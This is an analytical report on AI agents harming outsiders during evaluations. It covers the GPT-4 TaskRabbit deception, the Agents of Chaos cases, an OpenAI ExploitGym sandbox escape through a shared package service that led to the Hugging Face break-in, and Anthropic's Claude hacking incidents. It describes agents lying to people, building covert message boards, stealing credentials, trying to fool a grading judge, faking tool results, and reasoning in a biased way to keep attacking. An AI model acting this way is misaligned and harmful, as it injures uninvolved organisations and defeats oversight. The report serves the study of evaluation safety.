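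The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. An agent called Ash gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine unrelated to that researcher. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a social security number that the team had planted in a mailbox, but disclosed it when someone asked for the whole email. When a researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner, Ash noticed the trick in the channel where they had been talking, but not in a new private channel, where it deleted its memory and configuration files on the impostor's orders.

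Some failures came from a poor sense of proportion. A researcher asked Ash to keep a secret and delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its email program and lost access to its mail, but the secret stayed on the email provider's server. About ten messages with 10-megabyte attachments disabled one email server. Two agents told to respond to each other kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, or roughly 45,000 words. Generating that much text costs little, but neither agent had a rule for stopping.

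Although the study recruited volunteers, the agents still affected people without their consent. Ash published an account of its first week that named six researchers from the laboratory without their permission. In a test after the two weeks, a researcher posing as the owner told Ash to warn all its contacts about a dangerous man called Haman Harasha, and Ash emailed its entire list. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther, so the accusation could not damage a real person's reputation. It still alarmed people, and several wrote to ask about it within minutes.

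*Agents of Chaos* is a collection of case reports, so it can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in detail, including one in which two agents simply helped each other download research papers. They also describe five attempts that the agents resisted, such as a request to forge the sender of an email. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, but the paper does not record every unsuccessful attempt, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate.

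The study's results also can't be used to rank the two models. Ash, which used Kimi K2.5, was involved in at least seven of the eleven cases, but the researchers chose which agents to approach and gave them different tasks. OpenClaw was also at an early stage. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and people started most of the agents' actions. The cases are most useful as a list of things to measure properly. An evaluator could repeat each attack a hundred times in a sandbox with invented emails. Human volunteers would still be valuable for finding attacks to test.

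### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case of a tested model deceiving a stranger comes from tests of an early version of GPT-4, whose results OpenAI published in 2023. ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became METR, was studying whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and operate independently. During the test, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for small paid jobs, to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* separates the model's text from the researcher's, so readers can see who did what.

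| Step | Who was responsible |
|---|---|
| Deciding to hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs | The researchers, in their instructions |
| Supplying the TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card | The researchers |
| Writing the job description and the messages to the worker | GPT-4 |
| Clicking, typing and taking screenshots | A researcher, following GPT-4's commands |
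| Suggesting that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs | A researcher, replacing GPT-4's idea of asking another copy of itself |
| Claiming to have a vision impairment | GPT-4 |

The worker opened the account and solved one CAPTCHA. When a second arrived, the worker asked, apparently half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, then wrote that it had trouble seeing images. The published instructions include the false name but no order to deny being an AI, although ARC withheld their exact wording. The worker solved the second CAPTCHA, but it expired before GPT-4 submitted the answer. The researcher ended the test to avoid pressing the worker further.

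Later accounts made GPT-4 seem more independent and more successful than it was. OpenAI's short description, which Vice quoted, ended with the worker providing the results and omitted the fact that the CAPTCHA had expired. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Impersonated a Blind Person to Fool a Taskrabbit* named the wrong product and attributed the test to OpenAI. In 2025 The Preamble was still describing the assignment as solving a CAPTCHA, which implies that GPT-4 came up with the idea of hiring someone. Thinking Aides' *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* points out that few people had read the six-page transcript, which also explains how a model that could not get past a CAPTCHA managed to pay a worker. GPT-4 did write the lie, however, and the researcher had not suggested it.

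Strangers add realism partly by doing things that the designers did not anticipate. If ARC had asked a colleague to play the worker, the model would probably have lied to the colleague too, but the researchers might not have thought to script the worker's question about whether GPT-4 was a robot.

### Why consent is difficult

Informed consent requires that people are told about a study, understand it and agree freely. Trott explains in *Informed consent is central to research ethics* that committees called institutional review boards apply such principles to proposed studies and can refuse permission. The TaskRabbit worker had agreed to a paid job but not to a test of whether a machine would lie to them, and Pike had not agreed to anything.

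Evaluators are studying the agent, so they might not think of the strangers it emails as research participants. US federal rules define a human subject as a living person *about whom* a researcher obtains information, and they mainly cover research that the government funds or regulates. An evaluator could argue that someone who merely receives an agent's email falls outside that definition. AI researchers also often fail to report ethical safeguards even when they are clearly studying people. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, examined papers from two major conferences and found that about 9% had collected new data from people. Fewer than a quarter of those confirmed that the researchers had obtained ethical review, obtained consent or paid participants.

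Asking for consent can also spoil a result. To test whether AI could change people's minds, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Improve the News' *Reddit Threatens Legal Action Over Secret AI Bot Experiment* gives the argument in their favour, that people who know about an attempt to persuade them no longer react as they normally would. The argument is sound, but it does not entitle researchers to the information. The secrecy also made it harder for anyone outside the team to object as the study changed. According to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, an ethics board had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers then began tailoring replies to guesses about each user's age, race and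 politics without seeking new approval.

Most tests of agents do not fully face this conflict, because they measure what the agent does, not how people react. The agent has to believe it is writing to an ordinary person, but that person can know everything about the test as long as their replies don't reveal it. Recipients need to be unaware only when the test measures the effect on people, as in the Zurich study.

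### What each protection costs in realism

**Prior approval** can stop a harmful message before it reaches anyone, while still showing the evaluator what the agent tried to send. Reading 300 emails at two minutes each would take ten hours. The delay and the request form also show the agent that people are watching. Requiring approval may also push agents towards contacts that need no permission. In the Village's 2026 fundraiser, the agents promoted their campaign mostly to other AI agents and raised $510, compared with about $2,000 the year before. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the fall mainly to lower human interest, so the approval rule may have had little to do with it.

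Approval also protects people only from messages the reviewer recognises as unwelcome. Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the Zurich researchers read every comment before posting it, but the forum's members were still unwitting participants. In the Village, approval also depends on the agent's cooperation, because the operators enforce it with instructions. Willison pointed out that an agent with a browser could open a free email account elsewhere if nobody told it not to.

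Hiding the review from the agent would preserve more realism. The mail server could report a message as sent while holding it for a person to read. The agent would see only a slow reply, which is normal in email.

**A list of permitted recipients** can block emails to anyone else without the agent's cooperation, at least within one email account. The email software company Nylas (2026) offers rules for agents' accounts that check every recipient of an outgoing message, including anyone blind-copied. The list works well for an office assistant that deals with known customers, but poorly for a fundraiser or salesperson, whose job is to find new contacts. A blocked message may also reveal to the agent that it is being tested. An agent with open internet access could get around the list through a web form or a new account. In a later UK AISI test, a model created fake accounts to put pressure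 on a software maintainer.

**Disclosure** that the agent is an AI reduces realism only slightly in most tests of its behaviour, since a real company might also label its assistant as an AI. But it leaves the agent little opportunity to pretend to be human, which rules out some tests. It also changes how people respond, which matters if the evaluator wants to measure persuasion. It gives recipients little protection, because they learn that the sender is an AI only after opening the message. The email Pike received ended with a notice that its sender was an AI system and that conversations with it were public by default, so even a complaint might have appeared online. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Schneier published another unsolicited email, from a Claude agent that openly described itself as an AI with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10.

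Using consenting volunteers gives the best protection, but people who know about a test may behave unusually. *Agents of Chaos* was a search for weaknesses, so its researchers put far more pressure on the agents than most correspondents would. An evaluator can reduce this effect by asking volunteers to accept occasional emails from an AI over the next few months, without telling them when the emails will arrive or what they will be about. Some volunteers will still become suspicious of ordinary messages, and people who sign up probably like AI more than average. The evaluator also needs to restrict the agent to a list of permitted recipients.

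For the Christmas test, the operators could have recruited such a group of a few hundred programmers, put their details on ordinary-looking web pages and let the agents find them. This would still have shown that the agents counted how many emails they sent, rather than how many were appreciated. The operators would have learned less about how angry an unwilling recipient might become, but a short survey asking programmers whether they would like a thank-you email from an AI could have given some warning.

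## OpenAI's isolated security test and the break-in at Hugging Face

The agents in AI Village could write to strangers because Sage gave them email accounts. In July 2026, by contrast, agents in an OpenAI hacking test reached other companies' systems from an environment designed to have no internet access. They got out through a service that OpenAI had provided for installing software, so that they would have a usable computer. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and misused accounts on several other services.

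### What ExploitGym requires

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker might be able to use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that measures whether an agent can turn a vulnerability into an exploit. Its 898 tasks come from real vulnerabilities, with 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the program's source code, a description of the vulnerability and an input that triggers it. It then has to take control of a separate target and retrieve a flag.

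A run counts as a success only if the agent captures the flag through the assigned flaw. A second AI agent reads the transcript to check this, because agents often find another way in. In the results published in May 2026, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of them through the assigned flaw. In a few runs, an agent decided that the assigned flaw was useless and began searching for entirely new ones.

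Evaluators have to switch off some production safeguards to run this test. With OpenAI's ordinary safety filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it used any tools.

The agent also needs a real computer, because it has to build old versions of programs, run them, watch them crash and test its attack code. Wang and colleagues supply no specialised tools for analysing vulnerabilities, so the agent has to write or install any it uses. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes giving agents a command line, the programming language Python and a way to install packages, which are ready-made bundles of software.

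### One shared package service

Most packages come from public websites. OpenAI did not want its sandboxes to contact those sites, so it ran its own installation of Artifactory, JFrog's package service. When an agent asked for a package, the service fetched it from the internet and kept a copy for the next agent. This was more reliable than contacting the public sites each time, and nobody had to load every package in advance.

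The sandboxes therefore had no direct internet connection, but they could send requests to a service that did. Many of OpenAI's training and evaluation runs shared one login to the service, which did not keep their activity separate, so agents could leave notes for one another in storage meant for packages. Previously unknown flaws in the service also let agents use its internet connection for other purposes.

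On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent escaped the isolated environment only when it used the package service.

An offline collection of packages would probably have served the test almost as well. ExploitGym's tasks use fixed, mostly old versions of software, so a frozen collection would not have made them less realistic. The collection would have taken OpenAI some labour and storage, and agents would occasionally have found a package missing.

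### Earlier escapes from sandboxes

Models had got out of test environments before. In 2024, OpenAI reported that the target in one of o1-preview's hacking exercises had failed to start, so the model used a misconfigured part of the test system to start it and get the flag. In April 2026, Anthropic described a test in which researchers told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape its sandbox. It escaped, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* mentions a third case, which OpenAI made public on 20 July 2026, in which a model escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

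### Warning signs in May and June

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, except for the start of the June training run. That date comes from an OpenAI talk at a security conference, as reported in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training try to get missing files through the package service and start leaving notes there |
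| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service, and an OpenAI team notices around this time |
| 11 June | OpenAI starts training a highly persistent research model |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator control of the service, and on-call staff let the run continue |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the service; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes hacking tests |
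| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by unidentified AI agents |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and links it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The trouble began with broken training tasks. On 12 May, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have it and left a note in the package service asking for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board.

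OpenAI had several chances to stop this. The team that noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May did not get that information to the people who handled the later incidents. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board and as a route to other machines. They advised that there was no need to stop the run, even though stopping it would have delayed only one evaluation.

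After the service crashed on 4 July, OpenAI found unauthorised accounts and other signs that agents had taken it over. OpenAI removed the shared login, blocked the flaw the agents had used and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again. OpenAI had fixed a known flaw, but agents could still send requests to a service with its own internet connection, which was what made such flaws dangerous.

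### The break-in and its discovery

METR and the research organisation Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym that week. Roughly 1,200 found the new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the persistent research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers.

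If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them joined the board, so an evaluator who watched a few dozen runs might easily have missed the behaviour. But METR looked at 533 agents that were active on the board when the attack began, and over 90% of them joined the attack.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The next day agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production computers. Within 13 hours they had gone from one of these computers to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

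Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own computers. OpenAI had switched off filters of this kind for the agents that carried out the attack.

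When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files these agents had stored, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had used them, and OpenAI's package server had also appeared in Hugging Face's evidence.

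OpenAI's security tools found the misbehaving agents, but OpenAI had to talk with Hugging Face to confirm what they had done. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in 12 days after they regained internet access and about eight weeks after one of its teams first saw the message board.

### Who paid

Hugging Face suffered most of the damage outside OpenAI. Agents ran code on 41 of its production machines and gained full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories, some internal data, and credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's messaging system. They also changed a private code repository and proposed adding the change to the main code, but Hugging Face never merged or released it. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

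Hugging Face had to fix the flaws, rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and advise its users to replace their access tokens. Reconstructing the attack was also a large job. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's count of about 17,600 recovered actions over two and a half days inside its systems.

Other organisations had smaller losses. Agents took control of an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running for a related hacking benchmark, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal's own platform was not affected. In an update of 28 July to its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the other two. JFrog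 had to repair its product, and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) points to release notes that credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. Those repairs benefit JFrog's other customers, though an ordinary security review could have done the same.

OpenAI also had a large clean-up to do on its own systems. By 19 July, agents had administrator control of one of its research clusters and had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages, and began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage. They blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company and removed the package service from the research sandboxes. By 23 July they had shut down all known work with the persistent model's family, but they found and stopped one more version on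 29 July. OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the persistent model and of models derived from it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. The company later made lasting changes to its tests and paused training again in the autumn. It reports no effect on its products or customer data.

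### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym's tasks helped to cause the incident. Before it, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, despite many attempts. These were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The difference between unsolved and solved tasks is

relative chance of discussion = (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

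so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved.

Some of these tasks are probably impossible, because a flaw that crashes a program does not always give an attacker control of it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not have a working exploit for every task. According to METR, they estimate that roughly 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, or about 270 to 360. That is more than the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved, probably because METR counts a task as impossible if the *assigned* flaw cannot work, while OpenAI's version of the test accepted a flag however the agent obtained it.

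The scoring gave an agent no credit for giving up on an impossible task. In the May results, Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early after judging that a flaw could not be exploited. It spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, compared with 70 for GPT-5.5, and solved 7 tasks, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15. Some of its decisions to stop may have been mistakes, but others were probably correct, and the benchmark counts both as failures. A developer who chose models by this score would tend to prefer those that never give up.

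The scoring caused a second problem. Within hours of starting the July message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags from public information and could have submitted them for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a judge would examine how they had obtained each flag, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI had never added the judge to its version of the test, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

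Better tasks would have removed much of the motive, but they are hard to get. Deleting all 198 unsolved tasks would also remove the ones most likely to reveal a new ability, because evaluators can't tell whether a task is very hard or impossible until someone solves it. Evaluators could rely more on flaws that people are known to have exploited. Some of ExploitGym's Linux tasks use such flaws and have complete attacks on record. But a model may have seen the published solution, and Wang and colleagues regard the shortage of complete solutions as some protection against this.

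An easier change would be to let agents report that a task seems impossible and give them some credit for a well-supported explanation. Nobody could check every report, but agents would at least have an alternative to searching for a way to cheat. Evaluators could also set a shorter time limit for tasks that no model has solved.

### Longer reasoning and missing safeguards

OpenAI let the agents use different amounts of reasoning, in some cases far more than its products allow, to measure the most they could do. Agents with higher settings were more likely to use the message board. OpenAI chose the settings, so this pattern is not just a result of hard tasks taking longer. Longer reasoning may make an agent more willing to break rules when a task is hopeless, or it may just give the agent more time to come across the board. Either way, allowing more reasoning to get a better measurement also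 increased the risk.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate with the harness and instructions from OpenAI's products could be less than a hundredth of the rate with the sparse instructions it used for research models. A proportional drop would have reduced the 700 attackers to seven or fewer. The actual drop might have been larger, because many of the 700 joined only after others had found and shared credentials. It might also have been smaller, because OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary and says only that the rate "can" drop this far.

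This result suggests that OpenAI removed more than the test required. It had to remove the filters that block hacking requests, since GPT-5.5 could do nothing with them in place. But a model can attack an authorised target while following instructions to stay within bounds and avoid harming other systems. An evaluator could keep these instructions and measure how much ability they hide by comparing scores with and without them on a few well-isolated tasks. If the difference is small, there is little reason to risk leaving them out.

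OpenAI's instructions did limit the agents to the assigned flaw, and many recognised that Hugging Face was out of scope. One reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server, but continued anyway. A few refused to take part. The product harness may therefore work partly by repeating and clarifying a limit that agents already partly understood.

Monitoring would have interfered with the measurement even less, because a monitor can read an agent's reasoning without changing what the agent sees. OpenAI already used such monitors on much of its other work, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though this estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying the incident. Staff also might not have acted on the alert, since on 27 June they had received an accurate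 one and let the run continue.

A test without these protections still shows roughly what a model could do for someone who had stolen it, or inside a company that runs its research models without the usual controls. It is a much weaker guide to how the product would behave for a customer. These agents always knew they were in a test and constantly discussed its scoring, so the extra freedom did not make the situation more believable.

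### Where the accounts differ

Each organisation saw a different part of the incident. Hugging Face had records of the attacker's actions but could not see the test that led to them, so it described a single automated campaign by an unknown party. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI emphasised that the environment was "highly isolated" and that the models were trying to obtain the test's solutions. In its August reports, it added the missed warnings, the unsolved tasks and the lack of monitors.

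METR disagrees with OpenAI's first account of the agents' motive. It used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in how the test was scored, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the scoring was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. METR did not check these labels closely. OpenAI's August account also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scoring, but it names looking up solutions as a main motive. An evaluator who accepts OpenAI's version would concentrate on hiding the answers, while METR's version gives more reason to fix impossible tasks and tell agents plainly how they will be scored.

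OpenAI and METR also differ on whether agents falsified the record. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors rely on. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked tool results, where the agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. All the cases it found were small and obvious trials. OpenAI and METR may be referring to different records, but METR's finding is a problem for anyone who judges a hacking test from transcripts alone. Agents that were supposed to work separately also shared their discoveries on the message board, which made the test less reliable as a measurement.

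METR's investigation was only partly independent. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, beyond what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days on site, so they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They warn that it may have described the agents too charitably, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

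OpenAI and METR also agreed to leave several subjects out of the investigation, including the events in May, the quality of the safeguards and OpenAI's response. Outside researchers can study some of the agents' behaviour, as Anthropic later did with a simulated copy of the incident. But OpenAI is the only source for why staff let the test continue on 27 June and restarted it on 7 July.

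## Anthropic's tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 led Anthropic to check whether its own models had reached the internet during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations, and the company later found a fourth. The test environments were already connected to the internet, so the Claude models did not have to break out as OpenAI's agents had. In most of their written reasoning, the models described the systems they attacked as part of the exercise.

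### The set-up shared with Irregular

All four incidents happened in environments from Irregular, a company that tests unreleased models for several AI developers. Its most advanced environments simulate a company's network, where a model has to carry out a multi-stage attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one scenario in which the model helps a malicious employee get into a company's database. Irregular usually runs thousands of simulations before a model's release and has about 48 to 72 hours to do so.

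Each task was a capture-the-flag exercise against a fictional target. Anthropic's prompt told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but did not state a scope or restrict where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic blames the open connection on a misunderstanding between the two companies and reports that neither knew about it until July.

The models had gone through their normal safety training, but Anthropic had switched off the production safeguards. Anthropic later ran its product classifiers on three of the incidents, and the classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions themselves described an attack. The classifiers would therefore have stopped the legitimate exercise too.

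Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. This is reasonable for tests meant to include internet access, but Anthropic had told its models that they had none. In the scenario about the malicious employee, Irregular also gave the model its target's internal network addresses. Closing the connection would have made little or no difference to the realism of these tests.

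### What happened in the four incidents

| Model | What went wrong in the test | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | The model took credentials and user data, and deleted a user account in at least one run |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A fictional document named a software package that anyone could register publicly | 15 real systems installed a malicious package, and the model entered a security company's database |
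| An internal research model | The target shut down during the run | The model broke into an unrelated system and downloaded files |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The target became unreachable and the command for giving up did not work | The model took control of a machine and read one person's personal information |

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the simulated target before it found a real company's website. It then downloaded users' email addresses, read private data and deleted an account. Anthropic's July report mentioned the stolen credentials and several hundred rows of data, but not the deletion.

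**Mythos 5** found a document that told the fictional company's new developers to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package didn't exist, so the model published a malicious one under that name and waited for the fictional company to install it. It spent most of the run trying to open the accounts it needed, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies that check new packages, which probably limited the damage. One of them exposed its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's live database.

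The internal research model lost its target because Irregular's environment kept the target machine running for only 24 hours. That was too short for at least some of the seven runs involved in the incidents, which lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The model looked for a replacement and decided that neighbouring machines on the internet were targets for other competitors. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

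**The early version of Opus 4.6** disabled its own target in January 2026 by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It realised the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but an error in Anthropic's harness made the command fail. It tried to end the task seven more times. Between attempts, it looked for other ways to reach the flag and broke into a machine it took to be part of the exercise.

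A working way to give up might have prevented the last two incidents. Anthropic re-ran the internal research model from the point where its target disappeared and added a command for ending a broken task without penalty. The model used the command within four turns in every rerun. When the reruns started later, after the model had begun debating whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns in only 40% of them.

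The people affected by these mistakes had not agreed to take part, and most did not know about them. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The security company Sophos credits Anthropic with finding the incidents in its own records and disclosing them, but thinks it could have done so faster. Sophos's comments covered incidents going back to April, and the one from January took about seven months to find.

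### One fictional name and several developers

Other developers' models also attacked a real company in Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models, which had also been told it had no internet access, exploited a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. The model then found and used credentials for the site. Irregular had found no damage beyond the site's own data, but was still checking. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta confirmed a similar case involving one of its models.

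Irregular says that the name collision Anthropic disclosed affected several of Irregular's customers, and that different models attacked the same website. Opus 4.7 found accounts on the website with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI models had left behind. Reusing one environment for several customers makes each test cheaper, but it also repeats any mistake in the environment across those customers' tests.

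Irregular normally checks that a fictional name does not belong to a real company. It says that in this case the website was little known and its staff missed it. It also warns that someone can register a matching address after a test has been built. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that these are different explanations. Irregular's proposed remedies include checking names repeatedly, but this would directly solve only the problem of addresses registered later.

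Woodward also criticises Irregular for treating the disclosures as one incident on the grounds that they shared a cause. Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario in each of its first three incidents. The name collision cannot explain the malicious package or the search for substitute targets, although none of the incidents could have happened without the open connection.

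Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's July figures are consistent with this, since six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. But neither figure measures how often a model attacks strangers when its task is broken and it can reach the internet, because most runs probably did not have both problems.

An evaluator can cheaply prevent a fictional company's internet address from matching a real one. Internet standards reserve endings such as ".test", which nobody can register, but such an ending is an obvious sign of a test. Registering an ordinary address for the fictional company usually costs less than $20 a year and looks more natural. Registration would not stop a model from attacking a company with a *similar* name, so the evaluator would still need to close the internet connection or limit what the model can reach through it.

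### How a model can mistake the internet for a simulation

In these incidents, models treated real systems as part of a test and behaved worse than they should have. Evaluators usually worry instead that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use.

Realistic tests contribute to this mistake because they contain the same details as real systems. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, shows why such details may prove little:

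new odds that the system is real = old odds × (chance of the evidence if real ÷ chance of the evidence if simulated)

Suppose a prompt says there is no internet access, and the model starts by assigning a 0.1% chance that a system it finds is real. It then sees a convincing login page of a kind that every real company and half of all simulations would have. The chance that the system is real only doubles, to about 0.2%. If the model instead saw something that every real company but only one in 10,000 simulations would have, the chance would rise to about 91%.

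A model can therefore reasonably ignore a convincing login page after an evaluator has told it that everything is simulated, but it is much less justified in ignoring evidence that would be very hard to fake. The essay *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* argued that a capable model could identify real situations by estimating the cost of imitating them. After using about 50,000 tokens on the question, the internal research model instead concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, which no evaluator would build for a capture-the-flag exercise.

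Models may also have an outdated idea of the real world. Mythos 5 took the year 2026 on its computer's clock as a sign that the environment was staged. A model's training data ends months before anyone tests it, so the correct date can look like a made-up date in the future. Mythos 5 also failed to recognise the real organisations that vouched for the security of its connections.

Training also gives models reason to expect simulations. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the environment was simulated. Many of these cases came from computer tasks in which a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that those environments were simulated, and Anthropic suggests that such experience may make models assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

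### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told something false, and it was "arguably" reasonable for them to believe it. Anthropic also found it encouraging that its newest model, the internal research model, had stopped after recognising a real company.

Anthropic's September assessment was harsher. It found *biased reasoning*, in which models interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue, and *recklessness*, a willingness to risk harm to complete a task. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

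Part of the evidence came from showing individual pieces of the transcript to other copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the tool results to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly described only 1% of the results that way during the incident. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the researchers asked the copies directly about each result, while the original model often did not discuss whether the system was real. Still, the original model described 72% of the results as part of a simulation, so its silence explains only some of the difference.

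Mythos 5's answers also depended on who would read them. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked about possible harm, the model acknowledged it 13% of the time, compared with 27% when the question was presented as a private note that the operators would not see. This difference suggests that the model was not simply reporting a sincere belief.

Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders to examine Mythos 5's internal activity. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model wrote that the environment was simulated, the autoencoders produced text suggesting that it was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence, and it does not establish that Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real companies.

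The two views of the incidents are compatible. Closing the connection would have prevented all four, whatever the models believed, but the September findings make it less safe to assume that a model will stop on its own when an evaluator makes a mistake.

### Re-running the incidents with different evidence

Anthropic used resampling to find out what the models were responding to. Researchers changed something the model had seen shortly before a harmful action, then measured how often it still acted against outside systems over many reruns.

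| Model | Change to the transcript | Reruns in which the model acted against outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing a business that had existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the website saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A message to the model prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
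| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was simulated | About 45% |

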